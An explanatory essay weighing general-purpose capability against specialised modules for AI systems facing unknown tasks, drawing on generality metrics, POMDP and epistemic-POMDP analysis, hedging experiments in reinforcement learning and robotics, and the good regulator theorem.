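# General-purpose capability or specialised modules for AI systems that face unknown future tasks

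## What counts as general, specialised and unknown

Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make one broad system that handles many kinds of work, or combine narrow parts that each do one job well. When they know the jobs in advance, they can largely settle the choice by testing. The choice is much harder when nobody can list what the system will have to do. Some researchers then favour general capability as a hedge against surprises, while others still expect specialised systems to do better. An intermediate option is to reserve general capability for the parts of a system that have to handle unfamiliar problems.

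The maker of a household robot can prepare it to fold towels and make beds, because nearly every home has towels and beds. But the maker cannot know that one owner will buy an air fryer next spring, or that another keeps medicines in the spice rack. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO and for now lets owners book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. The expert is in effect the general-purpose part of the product.

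### Tasks, distributions and modules

A task is a situation together with a standard of success. Folding a shirt so that it fits in a drawer is one task, and folding the same shirt in under ten seconds is another. How finely to divide tasks is partly a matter of choice, so anyone counting tasks needs to state the division they use. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or merely predicting the next piece of text, and the system looks more or less general depending on the description.

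The task distribution gives the probability that each task will reach a system. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a system's generality as its average score across tasks, weighted by these probabilities. For a finite list of tasks, generality is the sum of Q(t) × f(t), where Q(t) is the probability of task t and f(t) is the system's score on that task, from 0 to 1.

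They illustrate the idea with engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot excels at both but fails at polo. Suppose this robot scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0, while a rival scores 0.7 at all three. If the sports are equally likely, the narrow robot averages 0.6 and the rival wins. If polo comes up only one time in ten, the narrow robot averages 0.81 and the rival loses. Which robot is better depends on Q, so someone who does not know Q cannot say. With unknown future tasks, nobody knows Q, and often nobody has even the full list of tasks.

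An average also doesn't show where a system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely the successes are spread. A smaller spread means a more general system. This measure needs to be read alongside the average, because a robot that can do only the easiest chores would otherwise score as very general, since its few successes lie close together.

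A specialist is a system built or trained for one task or a few related tasks. A generalist is meant to perform acceptably on many tasks, including some its builders did not build it for. A module is a part of a system with a limited job and a defined way of exchanging information with the other parts. Engineers like modules because they can develop, test and replace each one without reworking the rest.

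### Breadth against generality

Breadth is the number of tasks a system can already do. Generality, in the sense that matters for unknown tasks, is the ability to do or quickly learn tasks the system wasn't ready for. Dhar and colleagues' average mixes the two. A hypothetical system A might have 1,000 skills, none of which helps with anything else. If system B has 100 skills, and each extends to domains slightly different from the one where B learned it, then B has less breadth than A but more generality.

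On the day of delivery, A is plainly more useful. Whether it stays more useful depends on how far B can extend its skills. Suppose each of B's skills opens up only five neighbouring tasks, and those open up no more. B can then do 600 things, still fewer than A. If each of those new tasks opens up five more, B can do 3,100, assuming no overlaps. Much of the case for generality depends on whether newly learned tasks keep opening up others or stop after the first step, and we can't tell which from a list of a system's present skills.

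The same caution applies to robot demonstrations. Many impressive videos are evidence of breadth, but the research group Epoch AI advises against assuming transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it. It notes that most demonstrations show machines tuned to specific tasks in specific settings.

### Three measures of generality

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. They lean towards measuring this by counting the functions that a piece of software offers to other programs, though they admit that the count is not fully rigorous, since some functions are broader than others. They deliberately ignore the system's internal workings, so a content recommender with trillions of parameters is specialised if users can ask it only to recommend content.

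The other two measures concern ability. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of artificial general intelligence along two axes. The first is whether a system can already *do* tasks or can *learn* to do them. The second is scope, which ranges from anything at all to only the important things that humans can do. They prefer to measure how fast a system learns new skills, because a checklist of tasks never ends.

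Measuring learning speed only partly removes the need for a checklist, because an evaluator still has to choose what the system will learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, chose small turn-based games for its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark gives a precise measure of learning speed for games of this sort. The score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the system takes, squared. In an example from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, so the AI earns 1% rather than 10%.

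The three measures can rank the same systems in three different orders. Add to A and B a System C, a large language model that a company sells only as a translation service:

| System | Tasks users can request | Tasks it can do | Speed on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 skills, no transfer | 1,000 | 1,000 | Learns nothing new |
| B: 100 skills that extend | 100 | 100 | Fast, near its existing skills |
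| C: language model sold as a translator | 1 | Several thousand | Moderate |

A is the most general by the first measure, C by the second and B by the third. The entries are invented, but real systems have also done well by one measure and badly by another. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the leading AI models could already do a great deal of paid programming work in March 2026, but all scored below 1% on the new games. By September, though, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

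### Three kinds of unknown task

"Unknown" covers situations of very different difficulty.

The mildest kind of unknown task is a new instance of a known type. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that it had kept out of the training data. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make beds. Figure had trained them on these chores elsewhere, so only the rooms, furniture and objects were new. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise comparable model that had not first learned from a large dataset of human behaviour.

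A new combination of known parts is harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that the company tested on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. Given only the command, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching. When the company searched the training data for the source of this ability, it found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer and some open-source recordings from a different robot arm. The training data therefore included pieces of the task, but never in this order or on this machine. Researchers call this kind of success compositional generalisation.

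The hardest kind of task has new parts, such as a rule, object or goal unlike anything the system has met. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to be tasks of this kind. A player gets no instructions or stated objective, and has to work out from the screen what the actions do and what counts as winning. To check for novelty, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common. The games still rely on basic ideas such as persistent objects, simple geometry and gravity, and a learner would have nothing to start from in a task with no familiar parts.

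A task's kind depends on the system as well as the task. An air fryer is a new part for a robot that has never handled a basket or a drawer. Training can also move a task from one kind to another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate millions of puzzles resembling an earlier ARC test, have a model solve them, and train the model on the correct solutions. The test's puzzles then become new instances of a known type. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or design. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

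Progress on one kind may not carry over to the next, either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This is a single comparison on a small test, but it is what we would expect if the model had learned a genre of puzzle better than it had learned to combine rules in new ways.

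### Partial observability

A system can also be uncertain in a task it has fully learned, because what it observes may not settle what situation it is in. This is called partial observability, and the standard mathematical model of acting under it is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a paper on agents for the ARC-AGI-3 games, credits its formal foundation to Kaelbling and colleagues.

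A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action turns one state into another. It also lists the observations the agent may receive, with their probabilities in each state, and a payoff for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. It revises that belief after each action and observation. A solution is a rule that gives the best action for any belief.

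Suppose a robot finds a closed dishwasher, and the dishes inside are equally likely to be clean or dirty. Through the glass, clean dishes look shiny 80% of the time and dirty ones 30% of the time. If the robot sees shiny dishes, its probability that they are clean rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

Suppose that putting away clean dishes earns 10 points, putting away dirty ones loses 30, and running the machine again scores 0. Putting the dishes away has an expected value of about −0.9, so the robot should run the machine. But suppose it can also ask the owner, which loses 2 points for the interruption. If the answer is "clean", it puts the dishes away, and otherwise it runs the machine. This gives an expected value of about 5.3. With these scores, asking remains the best action until the robot is more than 93% sure that the dishes are clean. Asking moves no dishes, so its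 whole value comes from the information, which a POMDP includes when it calculates the expected value of asking.

A POMDP can't represent every unknown task, because whoever writes it has to list the possible states and observations beforehand. It can represent a home the robot has never entered as another hidden arrangement of familiar things. But if an apparent dishwasher is actually a pottery kiln, and "kiln" was never on the list, no amount of updating will give that possibility any probability. A modeller could in principle extend the list to cover every rule the world might follow, but in practice this would require too much computation. Goldfeder and colleagues note that planning under uncertainty faces severe complexity barriers in the worst case.

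### The level at which a system is general

Many systems that look general consist of specialised parts. Physical Intelligence calls π0.7 a single general-purpose model, but when it runs on its own, one component breaks the instruction into steps, a second generates pictures of what each step should achieve, and a third, the action expert, produces the movements. In Figure's robots, *Helix* pairs a slow network that handles meaning and goals with a fast one that issues 200 control commands a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a further layer that the company trained entirely in simulation.

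Large language models can also be divided into parts. In a mixture of experts, a component called a router sends each piece of input through only a few of many sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the success of such models favours specialisation, because a model that seems general performs best by using specialised sub-networks.

Conversely, El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that a large organisation may sell one narrow service while handling accounting, sales and personnel management internally. They also note that any computation breaks down into simple fixed operations, so every general capability is made of specialised pieces at some level. The contrast between general and specialised is therefore meaningful only at a stated level, whether that is the service a customer buys, the model inside it, or the parts of that model.

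Test scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its notes. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose, and 98.6% in one that also preserved its internal reasoning between steps. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a hand-written harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Opus 4.6 was a generalist by most definitions, but the system formed by the model and that harness was specialised in one game.

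## The hedging argument

The argument for general capability as a hedge works like the argument for insurance. A generalist gives up some performance on the tasks its builders expected, and in return it loses much less when something unexpected arrives. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows in advance which tasks the system will face.
2. The system often can't observe which task or environment it is in.
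3. A specialist does badly outside its own task.
4. A generalist gives up less on the specialists' tasks than it gains on all the others.

If all four premises hold, the generalist has the higher expected score. But the last premise depends on how often unexpected tasks come up, so no one can judge the argument without numbers.

### The coverage threshold

Suppose a company builds a set of specialists that together cover a share c of the incoming tasks. A specialist scores s on its own task and f on anything else, while a rival generalist scores g on every task. On average the specialists score c·s + (1 − c)·f, so they beat the generalist only if

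c > (g − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.95, g = 0.80 and f = 0.10, the threshold is 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%. The specialists gain 0.15 on each task they cover and lose 0.70 on each task they don't, so they need nearly five covered tasks for every uncovered one. Other scores give other thresholds:

| Case | s | g | f | Coverage the specialists need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 82% |
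| Better generalist | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 94% |
| Weaker generalist | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 59% |
| Perfect specialists | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 78% |
| Specialists that cope better with unfamiliar tasks | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 67% |

Each point the generalist gains raises the threshold by about 1.2 points. If the generalist matches the specialists on their own tasks, they can't win at any level of coverage. Making the specialists perfect on those tasks lowers the threshold only to 78%, because they have just 0.05 left to gain there. They have far more room to improve on unfamiliar tasks.

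Assuming that a generalist scores the same on every task favours the generalist, because a real one would probably do worse on strange tasks than on common ones. If it scored 0.80 on the covered tasks but only 0.40 on the rest, the specialists would need to cover 67% of tasks instead of 82%. The formula also leaves out what each system costs to build and run.

Rare but very damaging failures can change the threshold substantially. Treat the scores as success rates, and suppose that each failure on an uncovered task does damage equal to 10 times the value of a success. The specialists fail on 90% of those tasks and the generalist on 20%, so the specialists need to cover about 98% of tasks. If the damage instead comes from failures on covered tasks, as it could for a robot that hands out medicines, the generalist's 20% failure rate is the bigger problem, and the specialists need to cover only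 30%. If every failure does the same damage, the threshold stays at 82%. The risk of severe damage therefore strengthens the hedging argument only if the worst failures are concentrated among the unexpected tasks.

Even then, the best response may be caution. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, construct an extreme case in which an agent can repeatedly "stay" for 0 points or "switch". Suppose switching earns 1 point in 99% of the environments the agent might be in and loses 200 points in the other 1%. Always switching is the best behaviour in 99% of environments, but it loses about 1 point per step on average. An agent that chooses at random loses half as much because it switches half as often. Always staying scores 0, which is better than either, and requires no general ability.

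The same is true of the company's specialists. If they could recognise unfamiliar tasks and declined them all, they would score 0 on those tasks, whereas a generalist that attempted them would average −1.2 once the 10-point damage is included. The specialists would then outscore the generalist at any coverage.

### How much is really unknown

Builders usually know something about future tasks, and records of past requests can give them a rough estimate of c. A rough estimate is often enough, since the company only needs to know whether c is above or below 82%. But past requests probably understate how novel future tasks will be, because customers soon stop asking for things a system can't do, and nobody can have asked for help with a product that doesn't exist yet.

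A builder who can't estimate c at all can't calculate an expected score and needs another rule. One option is to minimise the worst possible regret, where regret is how far a system falls short of the best achievable score on the same task. If the better of the two systems sets the standard, the generalist's regret is at most 0.15, while the specialists' regret reaches 0.70 on an uncovered task. This rule favours the generalist, but it would do so even if only one task in a million were unexpected, because it ignores frequency. A builder who has any evidence about frequency has reason to use it.

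The premise that the system can't observe its task is true in some settings and false in others. A person who opens a translation app has already told the system what the task is. But a robot may not detect that a floor has been waxed until it slips, because a waxed floor can look exactly like a dry one. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) distinguishes such hidden changes in how the world responds to actions from the more familiar problem of noisy, blocked or ambiguous observations.

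Hidden tasks are a particular problem for specialists because the system has to choose which specialist to use. If it picks the right one for a covered task with probability r, the share of all tasks that reach the right specialist is c·r, which has to exceed 82%. At 90% accuracy, the specialists need to cover about 92% of tasks. Below about 82% accuracy, they lose even if they cover every task. A generalist can also fail under hidden conditions, such as a waxed floor. These conditions favour it only if it is better than the specialists at identifying them, or at acting sensibly before it has identified them.

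### The value and cost of keeping options open

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which people commit to a set of options now and learn what they need later. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studies how someone ranks sets of options when they will later pick one item from the set. A person with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. The extra options are valuable because the person is uncertain what they will want later. Someone who already knew which item they would pick would gain nothing from the others.

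*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis. In it, such a person acts as if they held coherent beliefs about what they might want in future. In a simple version, the probability of each possible need is multiplied by the value of the set's best item for that need, and the set's value is the sum of the results.

Someone buying a robot might expect to need help mostly with laundry (60% likely) or mostly with cooking (40%). A module that matches the need is worth 10 points, and the other module is worth 2. The laundry module alone has an expected value of 6.8 and the cooking module alone 5.2. Having both is worth 10, which is 3.2 more than the better single module. If the buyer were 95% sure about laundry, the second module would add only 0.4 and would not be worth buying even at a modest price.

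Flexibility of this sort has value only if someone finds out which option to use. If the robot never learns what its owner needs and has to use the same module every time, owning both modules is worth 6.8, no more than owning the laundry module alone. If the robot can ask the owner but loses 1 point for asking, the pair is worth 9. This creates some tension in the hedging argument, because the more completely the task is hidden, the less it helps to have many abilities in reserve, unless the system can also find out which one it needs.

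Extra options can also do harm. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves to fewer options, as a dieter might choose a restaurant with no dessert menu. A robot maker might similarly leave out the ability to use sharp knives if the harm from accidents would outweigh the benefits.

In this theory, the value of a set of systems depends on how many needs it can meet and how well, which is closer to breadth than to generality. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a single general system over a collection of narrow ones. In the example, the buyer gets all the flexibility from two specialised modules.

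### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues explain more exactly how an agent should act when its training leaves it unsure about the world. They study reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The usual aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most in the training environments. They show that this can be the wrong aim even when new environments come from the same source as the training ones.

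Their opening example is a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are. During training, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so map reading scores 100% and standard training produces a robot that relies on the map. In new zoos, the robot will misread some maps. If it reads only 85% correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though that method scored lower in every training zoo.

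The map shows where the otters are, but a robot with limited training doesn't know how to read every map. This has the same effect as hiding the otters. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about its environment.

The construction starts with the evidence D that the agent gathers in training. Many different environments are consistent with D, and Bayes' rule gives each environment M a probability P(M | D). At the start of each episode, chance selects one of these environments and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent can see what happens around it, but nobody tells it which environment it is in. The score of a policy π is its return (total reward) in each environment, averaged using these probabilities:

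J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

If the starting probabilities are right, J(π) equals the agent's expected return when deployed. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best policy for an environment the agent doesn't know.

An experiment with pictures shows how different this policy can be from the one that standard training finds. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. If it is wrong, it loses 1 point and guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 times. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with a standard RL algorithm. On new pictures, if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses. Since one label is always correct for a given training picture, the agent had no reason to learn to do anything else. Two variants performed equally well in training but did better on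 new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other ruled out each wrong label and tried the next most likely.

Crossing off labels is the best policy here. Suppose the agent thinks a picture is 64% likely to be a shirt and 36% likely to be a coat. If it always guesses "shirt", it makes 20 mistakes in 36% of cases, or 7.2 on average. If it crosses off labels, it averages 0.36 mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues also derive the best policy for an agent with no memory of its earlier guesses, which is to guess at random in proportion to the square root of each label's probability. In this example, the agent would guess "shirt" about 57% of the time and average about 0.96 mistakes.

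In some cases the best action is one that no expert would choose. Imagine two equally likely environments and two buttons. Button A earns 1 point in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, button B does the opposite, and waiting scores 0. An expert in the first environment always presses A, and an expert in the second always presses B. An agent with no memory should wait, because either button loses half a point on average. A modular system that could only choose between the two experts would never wait. An agent with memory can do better by pressing A once, observing the payoff, and pressing the right button from then on, which earns an average total of 18.5 points over 20 steps. Two specialists can therefore be very useful when the agent can find out which environment it is in, even though neither is a safe choice at the start.

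An agent needs to know when to hedge, and adding randomness to every decision does not replace that knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns with the goal at either the far left or the far right. A sensible agent without memory picks a side at random on the first turn, keeps going the same way, and succeeds on half of its attempts. If the tree has ten levels and the agent chooses at random at every level, it reaches the goal about once in a thousand attempts.

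### Experiments on hedging policies

Solving an epistemic POMDP exactly is impractical for something as complicated as a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues use an approximation called LEEP. They train four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalise each one for straying from the combination of all four. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales these to sum to 1. It therefore acts decisively when the four agree, but spreads its choices over every action that at least one of them favours when they disagree.

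They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games that generate their own levels. An agent trains on 200 levels of one game and then plays other levels of the same game. The comparison is with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), the thesis of co-author Jad Rahme, gives the scores on the full range of levels after 25 million training steps:

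| Game | PPO | PPO with a memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

A perfect score on Maze is 10, so success rose from about 51% to 65% of levels. Heist also improved. The difference on BigFish is small compared with the variation between training runs. Ghosh and colleagues report a clear gain on Dodgeball from their learning curves, but it doesn't appear in these figures. On Maze, the score rose with the number of policies, from 5.11 with one to 6.91 with eight.

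The middle column of the table is for an agent with memory. The agent learned to recognise which training level it was in with more than 99% accuracy, but this was little use in a level it had never seen. Memory seems to help only when training also gives the agent a reason to treat new levels as uncertain.

Hedging with LEEP can lower performance. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compares LEEP with PPO on all 16 games, and LEEP scores higher on only three. On Miner it scores 1.1 to PPO's 7.8. It also does badly on Miner's training levels, so the main problem there is that it never learned the game well. One likely reason is that LEEP splits its experience among four policies, while PPO uses the same amount to train one.

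ExpGen hedges more purposefully, using ten policies trained to win the game and one trained only to explore. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the system takes it. Otherwise, the exploration policy takes over for a few steps to try to reach a place where they agree again. ExpGen solved 74% of new Heist levels and 83% of new Maze levels, where the best earlier result was 66%. Across the 16 games, it scored higher than PPO on 13, tied on one and lost on two, so a better-designed hedge sacrifices much less performance.

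ExpGen works because exploration carries over to new levels better than goal-seeking does. Zisselman and colleagues rewarded the exploration policy for reaching places that looked different from those it had recently visited. On Maze, its score on new levels was 1.7% below its score on training levels, compared with a gap of 38.8% for policies trained to reach the goal. An explorer that tries to visit everywhere has much less to memorise than a goal-seeking policy, which can memorise the route through each training maze.

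A follow-up applies this to robots that learn from human demonstrations. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, asked people to steer a robot arm so that it pushed a peg into a hole of matching shape. Some of the demonstrators saw everything. Others saw camera images in which software had masked the shape of the hole, so they had to feel their way in. The robot learned from the complete images in both cases, and only the demonstrators' behaviour differed. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the robot had these success rates:

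| Demonstrators' view | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Fumbling slowed the demonstrators who saw masked images. For one shape, they needed nearly three times as many steps. Hiding too much also hurts performance. When Zisselman and colleagues used heavy visual noise instead of the mask, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot succeeded 21% of the time on the plus and 54% on the ellipse.

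Their theoretical analysis includes an error term that grows with √(I/m), where I is how much information about the task the demonstrator uses and m is the number of training tasks. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. The result is an upper limit on the error under several simplifying assumptions, including a finite set of actions, so it explains the robot's improvement only loosely.

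These results count against the premise that a specialist does badly outside its own task. The peg-inserting robot is highly specialised. With ordinary demonstrations, its average success rate on new shapes was under 20%, roughly consistent with the premise. With masked demonstrations, it was 98%, with no added breadth. In the coverage formula, better training can therefore raise f. However, this evidence covers only new peg shapes, not different tasks such as folding a towel.

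Language models offer a further test, because a model working on a mathematics problem may have to give up on one approach and try another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, build on Ghosh and colleagues' analysis to train models to do this. In their example, a search has four equally likely answers, only one of them right. A policy that can't react to feedback finds the right answer a quarter of the time, while one that rules out each wrong answer in turn always finds it.

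The gains on real problems were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. Compared with GRPO, a common RL method, the new method raised the models' average accuracy from 58.4% to 60.3%, from 63.5% to 65.1% and from 58.9% to 59.3%. In tests on the smallest model, it also used up to 50% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces). A modest gain makes sense because the agent in the four-answer example gets immediate feedback when an answer is wrong, while a model solving a test problem gets no such signal and has to estimate its own progress.

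### Support for hedging, or for generalists

Analysis of the epistemic POMDP proves that the best policy for an unknown environment can differ from the best policy for every environment seen in training. This result is sometimes a tempting argument for generalists, but it only favours policies that hedge and gather information, whether one network or twenty carry them out. ExpGen, for example, is a modular system with eleven networks and a simple rule for switching between them. The picture-guessing agent that crosses off labels needs only an ordinary image classifier and a list of past guesses.

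The Procgen agents are also specialists in the everyday sense, since each one learns a single game. It is then tested on new levels of that game, the mildest kind of unknown task. The comparison is between specialists that hedge and those that don't. None of these experiments compares a broad system with a narrow one, so we can't use them to judge how large g is relative to s.

The proof also assumes that the starting probabilities are correct, so it has the same limitation as the POMDP that left the pottery kiln off its list. A generalist might do better in an unlisted environment because it has experience of more kinds of environment, but that claim needs its own evidence.

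The hedging argument supports generalists more directly if they are better at hedging. This is plausible, because an agent that has met many kinds of problem may be better at noticing that its first idea has failed and may have more alternatives to try. The experiments don't rule this out, though the masked demonstrations show that a narrow system can also learn to hedge.

### Unknown unknowns

The argument from unknown unknowns is that builders may be unable to list even the kinds of task a system will face, so they should give it an ability that doesn't depend on a list. Economists interpret flexibility similarly. Nehring (1999) describes people who prefer more options because they expect contingencies they can't specify.

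Such people can still be unprepared. Ahn and Sarver study how the options people keep open relate to the choices they later make, and characterise the case in which someone has completely overlooked a need that then arises. This person doesn't keep options open for that need, because they see no reason to. Similarly, a company that expects surprises only in the kitchen may buy a robot with many cooking skills and then need help with a flooded basement. General capability is a better hedge than a long list of skills only if it extends to areas the builders never considered.

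One objection is that this argument rests on the value of adaptability, and that nobody has shown adaptability and generality to be the same thing. A sceptic could imagine a collection of narrow systems that together have every ability we want from a general one. If the collection lacks nothing of value, then we wanted the set of abilities rather than generality itself.

The best reply is that the thought experiment assumes a complete list of the abilities we will need. When future tasks are unknown, we don't have that list, so no one can assemble this collection. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that generality is valuable only for what it lets a system do. That is a reasonable basis for an engineering decision, but it means that generality becomes less valuable as the list of likely tasks becomes more complete.

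Once generality means more than breadth, adaptability is by definition a large part of it. This answers the objection, but the hedging argument now supports only fast learning and sensible behaviour under uncertainty. It gives no independent support to a system with a thousand fixed skills, or to putting every skill in one model.

Bacteria are the sceptic's best example, because they live almost everywhere and are among the most adaptable organisms known, yet no one would call a bacterium a general problem solver. But much of this adaptability belongs to populations. Bacteria multiply quickly and vary, so when conditions change, most may die while a few that happen to suit the new conditions survive and spread. Some populations also hedge in advance by keeping a few cells dormant, and these can survive an antibiotic that kills the rest.

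The example does show that a population of specialists can cope with surprises that no single member could handle. This works when failures do little harm and there is time to replace the members that fail. A company that runs thousands of copies of a program in simulation can adapt similarly, by varying the copies and discarding those that fail. A household with one robot and one kitchen can't do this, so it needs the robot itself to adapt.

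## What a system must remember when its next task is unknown

A robot that encounters something unexpected can gather some of the facts it needs on the spot, but others were available only earlier, before anyone knew they would matter. Several theorems describe what a system must remember in such cases to do well at whatever comes next. Their conclusions are narrower than the claim that a system facing unknown tasks should be a generalist, though they can look like proof of it.

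### The good regulator theorem and its repair

A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. If so, anyone who builds a good regulator also builds a model of the system.

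Their proof supports a weaker conclusion. It assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, and it measures success by how predictable the outcome is. Under these assumptions, the best regulator gains nothing by varying its response to the same state, so the simplest one follows a fixed rule. In the proof, "model" means only this rule. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that even a regulator that copied the state to its output would count. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes a different restriction by letting the outcome depend partly on chance.

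Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some information and stores a summary of it before a second piece of information determines which "game" it has to play. Storage uses resources, so the summary should be as small as possible without making any later decision worse.

A robot might see its owner get ready for work and have to judge whether they missed their daily tablet. In the evening, the owner either asks "Did I miss it?" or tells the robot to bring a tablet. A correct answer to the question earns 1 point. Bringing the tablet earns 1 point if the owner missed the morning dose and loses 4 if they didn't. Refusing to bring it scores 0, so the robot should bring it only if the probability of a missed dose is above 80%.

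| What the robot saw in the morning | Probability of a missed dose | Best answer to "Did I miss it?" | Best response to "Bring me a tablet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner stood by the bottle with a glass of water | 30% | No | Refuse |
| Owner walked past the bottle | 70% | Yes | Refuse |
| Owner left without entering the kitchen | 95% | Yes | Bring it |

A robot that only ever got the question could manage with two notes, "probably taken" and "probably missed". A robot that only ever fetched tablets could also manage with two, but it would group the mornings differently. A robot that may get either request needs three. If it had only the notes suited to the question, it couldn't tell a 70% morning from a 95% one. If those mornings were equally common, it would average 0.125 points on them when told to bring a tablet, while a robot that kept them apart would average 0.375.

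The general proof uses the same reasoning. If two sets of evidence lead to the same posterior (the probability of each possible state, given the evidence), every later decision is the same, so the smallest summary doesn't distinguish them. If the posteriors differ, a rich enough set of games includes one where the best decision differs, so the summary must distinguish them. The smallest summary therefore contains the posterior and nothing else, in whatever code the system uses.

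A "sufficiently rich" set of games can be very small. Two requests are enough here because only three posteriors are possible. If the probability were 60% on some mornings, neither request would distinguish them from the 70% mornings, and the robot could store both as the same state. But a robot that stores the full posterior can also handle requests its builders never considered, such as deciding whether to phone a pharmacist, as long as the right response depends only on whether the owner missed the dose. A system that doesn't know its next task therefore has reason to keep more information about the world.

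The theorem applies only when a system makes perfect decisions and is under strong pressure to save storage. A robot with plenty of storage could keep the whole morning's video and work out the probability only when someone asked.

### World models and long-term goals

Wentworth's theorem concerns the information a system stores about the present state. Other theorems concern a system's model of how the world responds to its actions, often called a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorems below, a world model consists of estimates of the probability that each action turns one state into another.

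Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need one. Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long-term goals must contain a world model, even if nobody deliberately built one in. Their limit on the error in that model is:

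|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. P̂ is an estimate of P that an outsider can calculate by giving the agent different goals and recording what it does. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent may have to achieve in sequence. For any goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate.

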